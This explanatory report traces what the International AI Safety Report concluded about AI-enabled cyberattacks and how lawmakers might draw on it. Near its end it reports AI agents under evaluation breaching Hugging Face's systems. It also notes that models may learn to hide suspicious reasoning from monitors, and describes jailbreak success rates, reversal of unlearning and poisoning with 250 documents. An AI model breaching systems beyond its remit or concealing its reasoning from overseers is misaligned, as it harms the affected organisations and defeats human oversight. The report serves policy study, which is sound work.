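# The International AI Safety Report's findings on cyberattacks and their use by lawmakers

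## What the International AI Safety Report is and who stands behind it

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, from writing text to programming. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads the independent experts who write it. About 30 countries, the European Union (EU), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations (UN) nominate people who comment on the drafts. Two full editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026, along with a preliminary version and two short updates. Both full editions cover what the technology can do, its risks and how to manage them, and both have a section on cyberattacks.

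Governments wanted the Report to give policymakers a common body of evidence. Cyberattacks are a fair test of whether policymakers use it that way. Anyone drafting an AI law against cyberattacks has to decide what counts as cyber harm, meaning the cyber-related danger or damage that triggers the law's duties, and that decision depends on what they think AI does for an attacker. Drafters could base their view on the Report, but only the laws and the papers behind them can show whether they did.

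### The Bletchley mandate

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, the countries represented agreed to support an international and independent report on frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. The statement lists the EU and 29 countries, including China and the United States. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair the work and promised to provide the secretariat.

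Under the terms the governments set, the writers would summarise existing research and produce none of their own. They would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, though their work should "help to inform both international and domestic policy making".

Those terms still hold, so a lawmaker who cites the Report is citing a summary of other people's studies, some of which may not have been peer reviewed. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) allow writers to use such sources if the sources are of high quality and the writers acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The Report also makes no recommendations, so lawmakers who use its findings have to devise the legal rules themselves.

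Governments named cybersecurity among the risks at the frontier of AI from the start, in the declaration they issued at Bletchley (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The February 2026 edition of the report narrowed its scope to such "emerging risks", dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright but keeping cyberattacks.

### Authors and hosts

Under the 2024 procedures, the chair decides the scope, picks the writers and has final say over the content, including the wording. Bengio has chaired every edition and now also co-chairs a separate UN scientific panel on AI (United Nations, *Panel Members*). *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the preliminary version known as the Interim Report, had 75 expert contributors. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, had 96, and the 2026 edition had more than 100.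 These totals include advisers and government nominees. A team of just over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Its lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria.

The writers have senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and outside reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the Report assesses. The writers decide which of the reviewers' comments to adopt. In the January 2025 edition, the contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

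The secretariat is split between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute when the first edition came out, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Its staff convene the government nominees, collate their comments, coordinate edits and advise the chair on whom to recruit as writers. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, Britain has agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home for it. The page also states that neither industry nor government influenced the content.

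That last assurance comes from the government that commissioned the work, so it should count for less than the procedures do. The procedures give Bengio the final decision, which is real protection. Still, one state employs much of the staff who handle the other states' comments, so the Report is less independent in its administration than in its text.

### Five publications in 21 months

The Interim Report came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. Its writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Because the results were so strong, Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

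*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) argued that annual publication was too slow and introduced the Key Updates, short reports that appear between full editions. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities and what they meant for several risks, including cyberattacks. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. The exact dates of the updates come from a press release by the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), and the date of the second full edition comes from PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

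| Date | Publication | Who nominated the advisory panel | Disclaimer on governments' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim Report | 30 countries, EU, UN | "does not represent" |
| 29 January 2025 | First full edition | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | "does not represent" |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | "does not represent" |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | "does not necessarily represent" |
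| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN | "does not necessarily represent" |

### What government backing amounts to

The governments described as backing the Report have not signed up to its findings, though a reader could take the word "backed" in its publicity to mean that they have. The press release for the Second Key Update, for instance, describes the Report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations".

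A government nominates one person, who need not be an official, to the Expert Advisory Panel. In January 2025, Japan's nominee came from Sony, Chile's from a university and the United States' from its Department of Commerce. Under the 2024 procedures, which governed the Interim Report and the first full edition, the panel meets at least twice while an edition is being written and comments on drafts, including a near-final one. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides, and the procedures include no veto. A member who still objects may ask for the objection to be noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Interim Report has a section headed "Differing views" near its end, but the contents pages of the two full editions list no such section.

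The later publications state more bluntly in their front matter that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the Report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. Until October 2025, the disclaimer also stated that the Report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The November 2025 version has the softer wording "does not necessarily represent", which leaves room for a government to agree. Neither wording commits anyone, so a government can back the Report, doubt its cyber findings and legislate on quite different lines without contradicting itself.

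Besides commenting, panel members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on panel members, last updated on 4 July 2025. The nominees are therefore an intended route for the findings to reach national lawmakers. The route is limited because each country has only one nominee, who often has no role in drafting laws.

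### The lists of 2025 and 2026

The January 2025 edition names a panel member for each of 30 countries and for the EU, the OECD and the UN. The February 2026 edition lists 29 nominating countries and the same three organisations, but doesn't name the members. The only country missing from the second list is the United States. The abstract for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) also gives the number as 29 nations.

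The usual phrase in the 2026 edition is "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct, since 29 countries and three organisations make 32, but a hasty reader could take it to mean more than 30 countries.

The United States still had a nominee in the British notice of July 2025, Abby Warren of the Department of Commerce. Saif M. Khan of the same department had held the American seat for both the Interim Report and the January 2025 edition. Both Key Updates of autumn 2025 refer to 30 countries without naming them, so they do not help to date the change more closely. The American absence from the 2026 list does not look like an ordinary vacancy, because the July 2025 notice kept Australia and the Philippines on the list as "awaiting nomination" when they had no nominee. Both are on the 2026 list, and the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) page names Liming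 Zhu of the national science agency, CSIRO, as the country's representative.

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the 2026 edition, and the large American AI companies reviewed it, but it no longer has a nominee from the US government. This report discusses the reasons alongside the American lawmaking record.

### The vocabulary of a cyberattack

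An invented example introduces the terms. A criminal gang wants money from a freight company. It first studies the company from outside, collecting staff names and noting which of its computers can be reached from the internet. One of them, a file-sharing server, runs software with a flaw that lets an outsider in without a password. The gang writes a small program to use the flaw and gets in. It then moves from the server to the machine that holds the customer records, copies them, scrambles the originals and demands a ransom.

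That sequence of surveying the target, breaking in, moving through the network and stealing or destroying data is called an attack chain. The flaw in the server is called a vulnerability. It would be a known vulnerability if the software's maker had published a fix that the freight company failed to install. If the defenders had not yet discovered or patched it, it would be a zero-day, which is worth much more to an attacker because the victim has no fix to install.

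The gang could use AI at one stage of this attack or at every stage. It might use a chatbot only to write a convincing email to the company's dispatcher. Or it might give an AI system the company's name and have the system carry out every stage without human direction. Only the second is an end-to-end autonomous attack. Much of the argument about AI and hacking concerns the wide range of cases between the two.

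Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the tools already available. If the gang could have copied an equally good email from a website, the chatbot provided almost no uplift, however fluent it was. Researchers can't measure uplift on real victims, so they often use capture-the-flag contests, hacking exercises in which players solve set puzzles and prove success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. People and AI models can both play, so their results are easy to compare. But unlike the freight company, a puzzle has a known solution and no one defending it.

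The company could also have used AI to find the flaw in its server before the gang did. The offence-defence balance is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. A model that finds vulnerabilities quickly might favour either side, depending on who runs it first and how fast the software's owners install fixes.

Lawmakers have to choose where in the chain cyber harm begins. A duty could start when a model can find the flaw, when somebody uses it to break in, or only when the losses pass a certain sum. Each choice requires different evidence.

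### Four levels of use

Lawmakers can use the Report more or less openly. Evidence of this use can appear in laws, in the codes or regulations made under them, and in preparatory documents, meaning the expert reports, explanatory memoranda, impact assessments and committee reports written to support a law. A search of these texts can find four levels of use. The examples are hypothetical.

The Report is *named in the legal text* when the wording of a law, regulation or code mentions it. For example, an article might require a regulator to consult the latest edition before revising its list of dangerous AI capabilities.

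The Report is *cited for a cyber finding* when drafters use it as evidence for a specific claim about AI and cyberattacks. For example, drafters might write in an impact assessment that AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities and cite the cyber section of the January 2025 edition.

*Cited only in general* means that a document cites the Report, but not in support of anything about cyberattacks. A typical case would be an explanatory memorandum that opens with a line about the growing international evidence on AI risk, cites the Report in a footnote, and then defines cyber harm with support from other sources or none at all.

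*No citation found* applies to a single named document, and only after somebody has searched it and found no reference to the Report under any of its titles. The Report began as the "State of the Science" report and was then called the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, so a search for its current title alone would miss a citation from 2024.

The levels measure visible use of the Report, which can differ from its influence. A civil servant may base a definition on the cyber section without citing it, and a minister's staff may cite the Report without having read it. The first level is also not always better evidence than the second where cyber harm is concerned. If a law named the Report only in connection with biological weapons, an impact assessment with one exact cyber citation would be better evidence that the findings reached the people who wrote the definition.

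## What the January 2025 Report concluded about AI and cyberattacks

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report covers cyberattacks in a seven-page section headed "Cyber offence". The report concluded that attackers were beginning to use general-purpose AI, and that this presented "growing but currently limited risks". Its findings describe the AI of late 2024, and later models have made several of them out of date.

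The January 2025 Report concluded that the risks of AI-enabled cyberattacks were growing because AI lets attackers work fast, run many operations in parallel and get by with less technical skill. It considered the risks limited because AI had so far shown ability only in tasks of low and medium complexity, and attackers still needed expert knowledge. The Report did not conclude whether AI would end up helping attackers or defenders more.

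### Help with single steps of an attack

The January 2025 Report found that AI lowered the barrier to entry at individual steps of the attack chain. In the freight company example, AI might sort through what the company had published about its staff and computers, then help the gang write the program that uses the flaw. Someone in the gang would still have to know a good deal about hacking. The Report notes that reading public information faster does not make anyone an expert, and that people who use AI to exploit vulnerabilities have to supply much of the specialist knowledge themselves.

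Ransomware attacks, like the one on the freight company, show where such help would matter. People usually survey the target and break in by hand, then release malicious software (malware) that spreads by itself. Breaking in is the hard part, and it often fails. State-sponsored hackers were already trying out AI to speed it up. The January 2025 Report cites Microsoft's list of how such groups had used AI, which includes translating technical papers, analysing publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, reading up on satellite communications and fixing errors in scripts. Much of this is research and routine troubleshooting, but the list also includes developing ways for malware to escape detection.

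The January 2025 Report also stated that no published system had autonomously carried out a real-world intrusion into a network. This was probably the most reassuring finding in the section, but the word "published" limits it to systems that researchers and companies had described openly. It would not cover a better system that a government or a gang had built in secret.

### Progress since the Interim Report

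The Interim Report of May 2024 had rated AI's abilities lower than the January 2025 Report did. It said AI could handle basic challenges and narrow tasks, such as hacking a highly insecure website, but apparently not multi-step attacks that require planning. It found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated tasks in a way that might favour attackers.

Eight months later, the January 2025 Report said that AI had become significantly better at finding vulnerabilities. It gave several examples, three of which should be interpreted with some care.

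The AI Cyber Challenge was a competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Entrants built systems that could find, exploit and repair flaws without human help. The systems worked on real open-source software, whose code anyone can read, but the organisers had planted the flaws.

Another example was a Google system called Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Nobody had planted the flaw, and its discovery led to a repair instead of an attack. The January 2025 Report says in its executive summary that the AI had human assistance.

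The third example involved AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) tested a team in which one agent explored a target and chose which other agents to send in. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) On 14 real-world vulnerabilities, the team did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier set-ups. The January 2025 Report cites this as evidence that AI can find "previously unknown" vulnerabilities, though not very complicated ones. But Zhu and colleagues use "zero-day" for a vulnerability the agent did not know about in advance. The researchers evidently knew about all 14, since they built the test from them. A lawmaker who assumed the usual definition of "zero-day", which the Report also uses, would think the result was stronger than it was.

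### Why source code was easier than a live network

The January 2025 Report distinguishes between two tasks that people tend to call hacking. The first is finding flaws in a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote. AI could help with this "to some extent", though traditional methods still dominated. The second is breaking into a running system from outside, where AI had "low to moderate success".

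Access to the code explains much of the difference. An AI system that has the source code can read the part that contains the flaw. An AI system attacking a network starts with little or no knowledge of how the target works inside, and it has to carry out every stage of the attack chain without being told whether it is on the right track. Human hackers handle this by guessing how the system behaves, testing the guess and changing their plans when it is wrong. That kind of work had not been fully automated.

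It also leaves little room for error, because a single wrong character can make an attack fail. Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks (2024), in *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security*, recorded a near miss of this kind even in a source-code task. A web server mishandled a type of request called TRACE when it included an overlong line of extra information. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, wrote a long enough line but sent it with an ordinary GET request. Changing "GET" to "TRACE" would have triggered the flaw.

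Errors like this add up over a long attack. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot retry will complete a ten-step attack only about a third of the time.

### What the tests measured

The writers put three sets of results in one chart to show how quickly AI was improving.

| Test | What the AI had to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge material | Trigger flaws planted in a copy of a web server | GPT-4o: 21% | o1-preview: 79% |
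| Cybench | Solve professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles | Claude 3 Opus: 10% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 17.5% |
| OpenAI's internal contests | Solve high-school-level capture-the-flag puzzles | GPT-4o: 20% | An o1 model: 43% |

The jump from 21% to 79% is the most striking result and the easiest to misread. Ristea and colleagues used 14 flaws that the challenge's organisers had planted in Nginx, a popular web server. For each flaw, they gave the model the files that contained it, the code of the program that would test the model's answer, and the type of error to cause. They had already repaired the other flaws so that those would not interfere with the test. The model then wrote an input for the server, and it succeeded if the input caused the right error. Otherwise, it reviewed its attempt and tried again, with up to eight attempts in all.

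The model o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, triggered 11 of the 14 flaws, compared with three for GPT-4o. It was also cheaper to run, at $31 against $75, because it needed fewer tries. The January 2025 Report describes the 11 out of 14 result as "autonomously detecting 79% of vulnerabilities", but the researchers had first shown the model where to look. It might have found a much smaller share in an unfamiliar program. One of the three researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, was also a member of the Report's writing group.

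*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test, with 40 puzzles from four recent contests for professionals. The puzzles cover cryptography, forensics and breaking into software. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved four puzzles and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven, so the rise from 10% to 17.5% is a difference of three puzzles.

The Cybench results also suggest that the Nginx jump is less general than it looked. o1-preview solved four Cybench puzzles and GPT-4o solved five. A difference of one puzzle means little, but o1-preview did not have the large lead it had on Nginx.

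Zhang and colleagues rated each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it had taken, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without guidance, no model solved a puzzle that had taken people more than 11 minutes. When the researchers guided the models by splitting a puzzle into smaller questions and asking them in order, GPT-4o solved one that had taken people 52 minutes. With three attempts and a more flexible way of typing commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken people just over two hours. The 11-minute limit applies to AI working alone, and a skilled attacker could presumably guide a model much as the researchers did.

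The January 2025 Report also mentions a study in which various models, some of them advising each other, did about as well as people who had around 35 minutes per task. This is consistent with the 11-minute finding from Cybench, because the 11 minutes is the fastest team's time in a contest, while the 35 minutes is the time people were allowed on different tasks.

OpenAI's contests were the easiest of the three at the level shown in the chart. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school puzzles, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones, with ten attempts at each. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that an in-house expert decides each puzzle's level. By then the company had stopped reporting high-school results because the puzzles had become too easy to be useful for assessing risk.

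The January 2025 Report concluded from these and other results that AI models "still cannot beat human experts" and struggle with more complex scenarios. It noted that OpenAI had classed o1 as low-risk for cyberattacks and that Google had found no gains with Gemini 1.5 on its own capture-the-flag tests. The comparison with human experts did not hold for long. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, November 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had outperformed 93% of the human entrants in one of that year's hardest capture-the-flag contests.

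The chart ends with o1. A mark beside the cyber section's key findings refers readers to Bengio's late note about o1's successor, o3. Bengio reports much stronger results in programming, abstract reasoning and science, but includes no cyber tests. He writes that earlier progress in programming and science had produced more evidence of cyber risk. He adds that o3 might also help protect against malicious use, and that the available information could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks.

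### Whether attackers or defenders gain

The January 2025 Report judged that better AI was likely to shift the balance towards attackers only if one of two conditions held. The first was that AI automated tasks attackers need without automating the matching defences. The second was that attackers got the most advanced AI while some defenders did not.

Hidden flaws in computer hardware illustrate the first condition. An attacker could use AI to help embed such a flaw and would choose how well to conceal it, while the defender has to look for it without knowing what it is or whether it exists. The January 2025 Report cites Stuxnet, malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear facilities by manipulating industrial equipment, as proof that attacks on such systems can do physical damage. According to the Report, there was no known public evidence that anyone had used AI to automate attacks of this kind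 on working systems. The Report also gives an example that favors defenders, in which chip designers can use AI to find and remove vulnerabilities during the design stage.

The second condition depends more on who can adopt the technology, and how fast, than on the technology itself. Small and medium-sized firms may be unable to afford AI defences. Hospitals hold very sensitive data, but they have little money for security and run a mix of old networks. The operators of electricity substations and other critical infrastructure have to meet strict requirements and are wary of new technology. Attackers have none of these constraints. All this is plausible, but the January 2025 Report cites no study of how quickly any of these organisations were adopting AI defences.

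The argument about legacy code, meaning software already in use, is stronger because it holds even if attackers and defenders have the same AI. A software company can use AI to check new code before releasing it, but much of the older code running in hospitals, banks and power stations has never been checked this way. When someone finds a flaw in that code, the organisation has to test the fix before installing it, in case it disrupts something else. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, systems remained exposed for weeks although a fix was available.

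If AI makes flaws quicker to find but not to fix, attackers have more time to exploit each one. The January 2025 Report predicted a "critical transition period" while defenders work through old code, and said that slow adoption by small firms and critical infrastructure could make the imbalance worse. The Interim Report had already mentioned slow patching, and the January 2025 edition added the two conditions and the idea of a transition.

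### Two difficulties for policymakers

The writers thought the risk "at least partially manageable" in principle. They named two main difficulties for policymakers who try to manage it.

The first is to find out reliably what AI can do. Tests can make a model look too strong, because their puzzles and code often come from public websites and the model may have seen them, or even the solutions, during training. Tests can also make a model look too weak, because researchers may fail to bring out everything it can do and usually count a near miss as a failure. For example, GPT-4o's attempt on the web server scored nothing, though a person with moderate experience could have corrected it.

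The January 2025 Report called for more studies of how AI performs across a whole attack in realistic conditions, such as in test versions of industrial systems. It also called for better measurements of how long the same tasks take people, and for research on attackers working with AI. Research on such attackers matters because the Report predicted that experts would stay involved, while most of the results in its chart came from models working alone.

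The second difficulty is restricting misuse without weakening defence. Defenders do offensive research themselves to learn how attacks work. They hire people to break into their own systems, and they look for the same flaws an attacker would. A country that restricted such research might weaken its own security, especially if other countries did not do the same. The SQLite case shows how hard it would be to decide what to restrict, because a ban on AI that finds unknown vulnerabilities would have prevented a discovery that made the software safer.

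The same problem arises when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Outside researchers can then study the model and find its faults, but attackers can also use it where the developer cannot see them. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

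## What the 2025 Key Updates and the 2026 edition changed

Between January 2025 and February 2026, the Report's findings on cyberattacks changed most on whether attackers were using AI. The January 2025 edition described attackers as only beginning to use it. By February 2026, the Report found "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored hackers were actively doing so. Its findings on autonomous attacks changed less, and it was no closer to establishing whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

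### The First Key Update

The First Key Update of October 2025 has three paragraphs on cyberattacks, but none of the five highlights at the front mentions the subject. The highlights cover topics including mathematics, biological weapons and jobs.

The main claim in those paragraphs is that performance in tests was "translating into real-world impacts", both good and bad. For the bad impacts, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on AI companies' reports about their own users. Most of the uses the companies reported were already on the Microsoft list in the January 2025 edition, but that list covered only state-sponsored groups. The update adds criminals and cites Europol, the EU's police agency, on the spread of malicious language models that make crime easier for beginners.

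These reports show that attackers used AI, but not that better test scores lead to more or worse attacks, as a reader might infer from the word "translating". The 2026 edition itself warned that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into what AI could do in a real attack.

Bengio and colleagues also wrote in the update that the time defenders have to fix a flaw after its disclosure had shrunk to days in some cases and would probably shrink further. They attributed this to AI's new skills but did not measure AI's share of the change, and their source was a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The 2026 edition's cyber section does not repeat the claim.

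The same forecast gives a 95–100% chance that AI will make cyber offence more effective and efficient by 2027. It also predicts that AI will help with defence, so it does not show which side will gain more.

AI models had improved partly because developers had trained them to work through problems step by step. On one set of software and reasoning tasks, the best AI succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person over two hours. A year earlier, it had that success rate on tasks that take a person 18 minutes. AI also competed with top human teams in hacking contests, and in DARPA's contest one system found 77% of the planted flaws. But it still had significant weaknesses at carrying out a full attack sequence without guidance. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the main near-term threat was people working with AI, which a law limited to attacks by AI acting alone would not have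 covered.

AI might also make cyberattacks easier without any attacker using it. Programmers increasingly use AI to write code, which can introduce flaws into widely used software. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers said they used AI tools daily. Another study estimated that AI wrote 30% of the Python functions (small units of code) that Americans contributed to open-source projects in 2024. A legal definition of cyber harm that depends on misuse would not cover such flaws, because nobody misused AI to create them.

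The update gives two opposing arguments about the offence-defence balance. Defenders have to find and fix every critical flaw, because an attacker needs only one. But an attacker usually has to take several steps, and the defender could notice any of them. The gang that attacked the freight company needed only one unpatched server to get in, but an alert company might have detected the gang at any later step. AI could strengthen either side's advantage, and the update leaves the question open.

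### Safeguards in the Second Key Update

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which followed in November 2025, is about safeguards. It mentions cyberattacks only in passing, when it summarises the previous update, discusses AI's coding skills, and lists the risks that companies' safety policies cover. Still, many of the safeguards it describes would apply to a gang that asked a chatbot to write a program for breaking into a server.

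A developer can try to keep harmful knowledge out of a model's training data. This seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with building weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Hacking is a difficult case because honest customers value the same coding skills. The International AI Safety Report uses it as an example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

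Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. They attack their own models with inputs designed to get past the safeguards, then train the models to resist those attacks. Outsiders keep finding new attacks that work. One study invited many people to try and recorded more than 60,000 successful attacks. Developers reported that the success rate had been falling slightly, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, which makes the safeguards poor protection against a criminal gang that can easily try that often.

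If the model doesn't refuse, monitoring software may still catch the request, the answer or the reasoning the model writes out in between. Developers combine these safeguards so that one can stop what another misses, though attacks designed to break each layer have beaten several at once. But if developers use what they see in a model's reasoning to correct it, the model may learn to hide the suspicious steps and still produce the harmful output.

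The gang could avoid this monitoring by downloading an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and running it on its own computers. According to Bengio and colleagues, such models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and the gap had been shrinking. If that was also true of hacking skills, attackers could get any help a closed model could give them from an unmonitored open one within a year. Researchers have tried to make open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous abilities, but others have reversed this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the original training data seemed harder to undo, but for hacking that again means losing useful coding skills.

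At least 12 AI companies had published or announced safety frameworks by then, over half of them in 2025. In a framework, a company describes how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they reach certain levels of dangerous ability. The frameworks mostly cover cyber capabilities, autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under a typical framework, a company that found its model was too good at hacking might restrict access to it, delay its release or guard its weights more closely.

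The frameworks often leave out how much harm a company would accept. Many do not connect a model's abilities to their real-world effects, so readers have to infer the acceptable level of risk from the company's planned response. A legislator who copied a cyber threshold from one of them would also adopt the company's unexplained judgement about acceptable risk. Many of the measures are voluntary, and one study found that companies had been worst at keeping their promises on securing model weights. This matters for cyberattacks because someone who steals a closed model's weights can use the model as freely as an open one.

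Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help someone make biological weapons. The update gives no comparable example for hacking.

The International AI Safety Report describes early government frameworks, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and South Korea's Basic Act on AI, but says it is too early to judge whether they will work.

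### Attackers' use of AI in the 2026 edition

The February 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025. Its cyber section is seven pages long, as in the previous edition, but contains much more about actual attackers.

Underground markets were selling ready-made AI hacking tools and AI-written ransomware, which Bengio and colleagues say lowered the skill needed for an attack. Government-linked groups were using AI to write code for hacking tools. Security researchers had also found experimental malware that, while running, requests new code from an AI service to get past antivirus software. This malware stops working properly once the AI provider suspends the attacker's account. Attackers could avoid that by building the AI model into the malware, but models at the time were too large.

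The 2026 edition says that evidence of real-world use has "emerged" since January 2025. That slightly overstates the change, since the first edition had already cited Microsoft's list. The new edition adds reports from more companies about a wider range of attackers.

The International AI Safety Report could not determine whether these developments had made cyberattacks more common or more damaging. Recorded attacks had increased, but that may be because defenders had become better at detecting them. A table in the report grades AI's likely contribution to several types of threat. Overall, the report found that AI had mainly made existing methods faster or larger in scale and had not created new kinds of attack.

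The 2026 edition is not quite consistent about AI's effect on the scale of attacks. In the key findings, it says it is uncertain whether AI has increased their overall scale and severity. Later in the section, it says that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" and that only AI's exact effect on frequency is unknown. Lawmakers could quote either passage, but the first is safer because the edition goes on to explain that it is hard to establish what caused the increases.

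### Why people were still involved

The 2026 edition again found that AI's hacking skills were uneven. AI was good at finding flaws in publicly available code, partly because it had seen so much code in training, but it lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. Good results on source code also did not carry over reliably to systems whose code the attacker could not see, a gap much like the one reported in January 2025.

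Results in capture-the-flag contests could be uneven. One AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional one.

The 2026 edition has a new chart of test results, which keeps Cybench, the set of professional puzzles from the January 2025 chart, and adds tests in which AI has to trigger known flaws in real software or analyse how malware behaves. Analysing malware is mainly a defender's job, so the new chart also covers a little of what AI can do for defenders. Bengio and colleagues report improvement in several areas, at least in research settings, but most available tests still measured single skills rather than a whole attack.

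AI did worst on long attacks. It issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what it had already done, and could not recover from simple errors without help. In the freight company example, it might get into the file-sharing server and then lose track of which password it had found there. A person could correct the mistake in seconds, but an AI system working alone might waste the rest of the attack.

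People chose the strategy, divided the work into manageable parts and stepped in when something went wrong. AI did technical jobs within that plan, such as writing code or identifying targets, and the share of the work it could do was growing. Researchers had shown in laboratories that AI could probe networks for weaknesses by itself, and one AI company had reported a real intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

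No one had reported an end-to-end autonomous cyberattack in the real world. In the key findings, Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and then that fully autonomous attacks "have not been reported". The second claim is weaker and easier to defend, because a victim might not know how much of the work AI had done.

The finding on autonomy is now out of date because, in the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) examines the incident.

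### The dual-use dilemma

The main message for policymakers in the 2026 edition, as in January 2025, is that restrictions on AI hacking tools can harm defenders. If an AI company blocked every question about hacking, a criminal could switch to an open-weight model, while a hospital's security team might have to work without AI help.

AI companies could be more selective by closing the accounts of known attackers, and they used software to look for typical signs of misuse, such as requests for malware. Some had begun to restrict certain products in sensitive fields, including cybersecurity, to vetted organisations. Vetting addresses the dilemma better than a general ban because access depends on who is asking, but it doesn't restrict models that anyone can download.

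The International AI Safety Report also gives a reason why defenders may be slow to adopt AI. There were no standard methods for checking the quality of AI security tools, and operators in critical sectors need tools they can rely on. Attackers can use a tool that often fails, because they can try again. The January 2025 edition had mostly attributed slow adoption to cost, old systems and strict requirements. Governments could do more about a lack of standards than about those obstacles.

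In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the offence-defence balance depends partly on decisions about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. Defenders could also benefit from AI that finds and fixes flaws before attackers discover them, or that rewrites large amounts of old code to make it more secure. If such rewriting became practical, it would help with the problem of legacy code, which was the January 2025 edition's strongest argument for expecting attackers to gain.

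Bengio was more pessimistic in an interview for the launch, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, where he said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use. This comparison is narrower than the offence-defence balance, because defenders can also protect themselves by fixing their software. Bengio concluded that it was up to policymakers to act next.

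The edition contains no formal recommendations, but its cyber section comes close to one when it says policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance" between encouraging quick responses to attacks, supporting open research that helps defence, and limiting the spread of offensive capabilities. This is too general for a legislator to use in setting a threshold, and supporters and opponents of almost any cyber provision could cite it.

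The 2026 edition covers attacks on AI systems in a separate box, because its cyber section is mainly about attacks that use AI. An attacker might give an AI system malicious instructions, corrupt the information it relies on, or interfere with its development so that it later behaves in ways its owners did not intend. The Second Key Update includes a finding that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can cause unwanted behaviour in response to certain prompts. Experts disagree about whether ordinary security measures will prevent the more serious kinds of tampering. A definition of AI cyberattacks limited to those carried out with AI would miss a real danger, because an attack on an AI system that guards a company's network could expose the rest of the network.

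### Four claims compared

The table leaves out the Second Key Update because it contains no new findings on these claims.

| Claim | January 2025 edition | First Key Update, October 2025 | February 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
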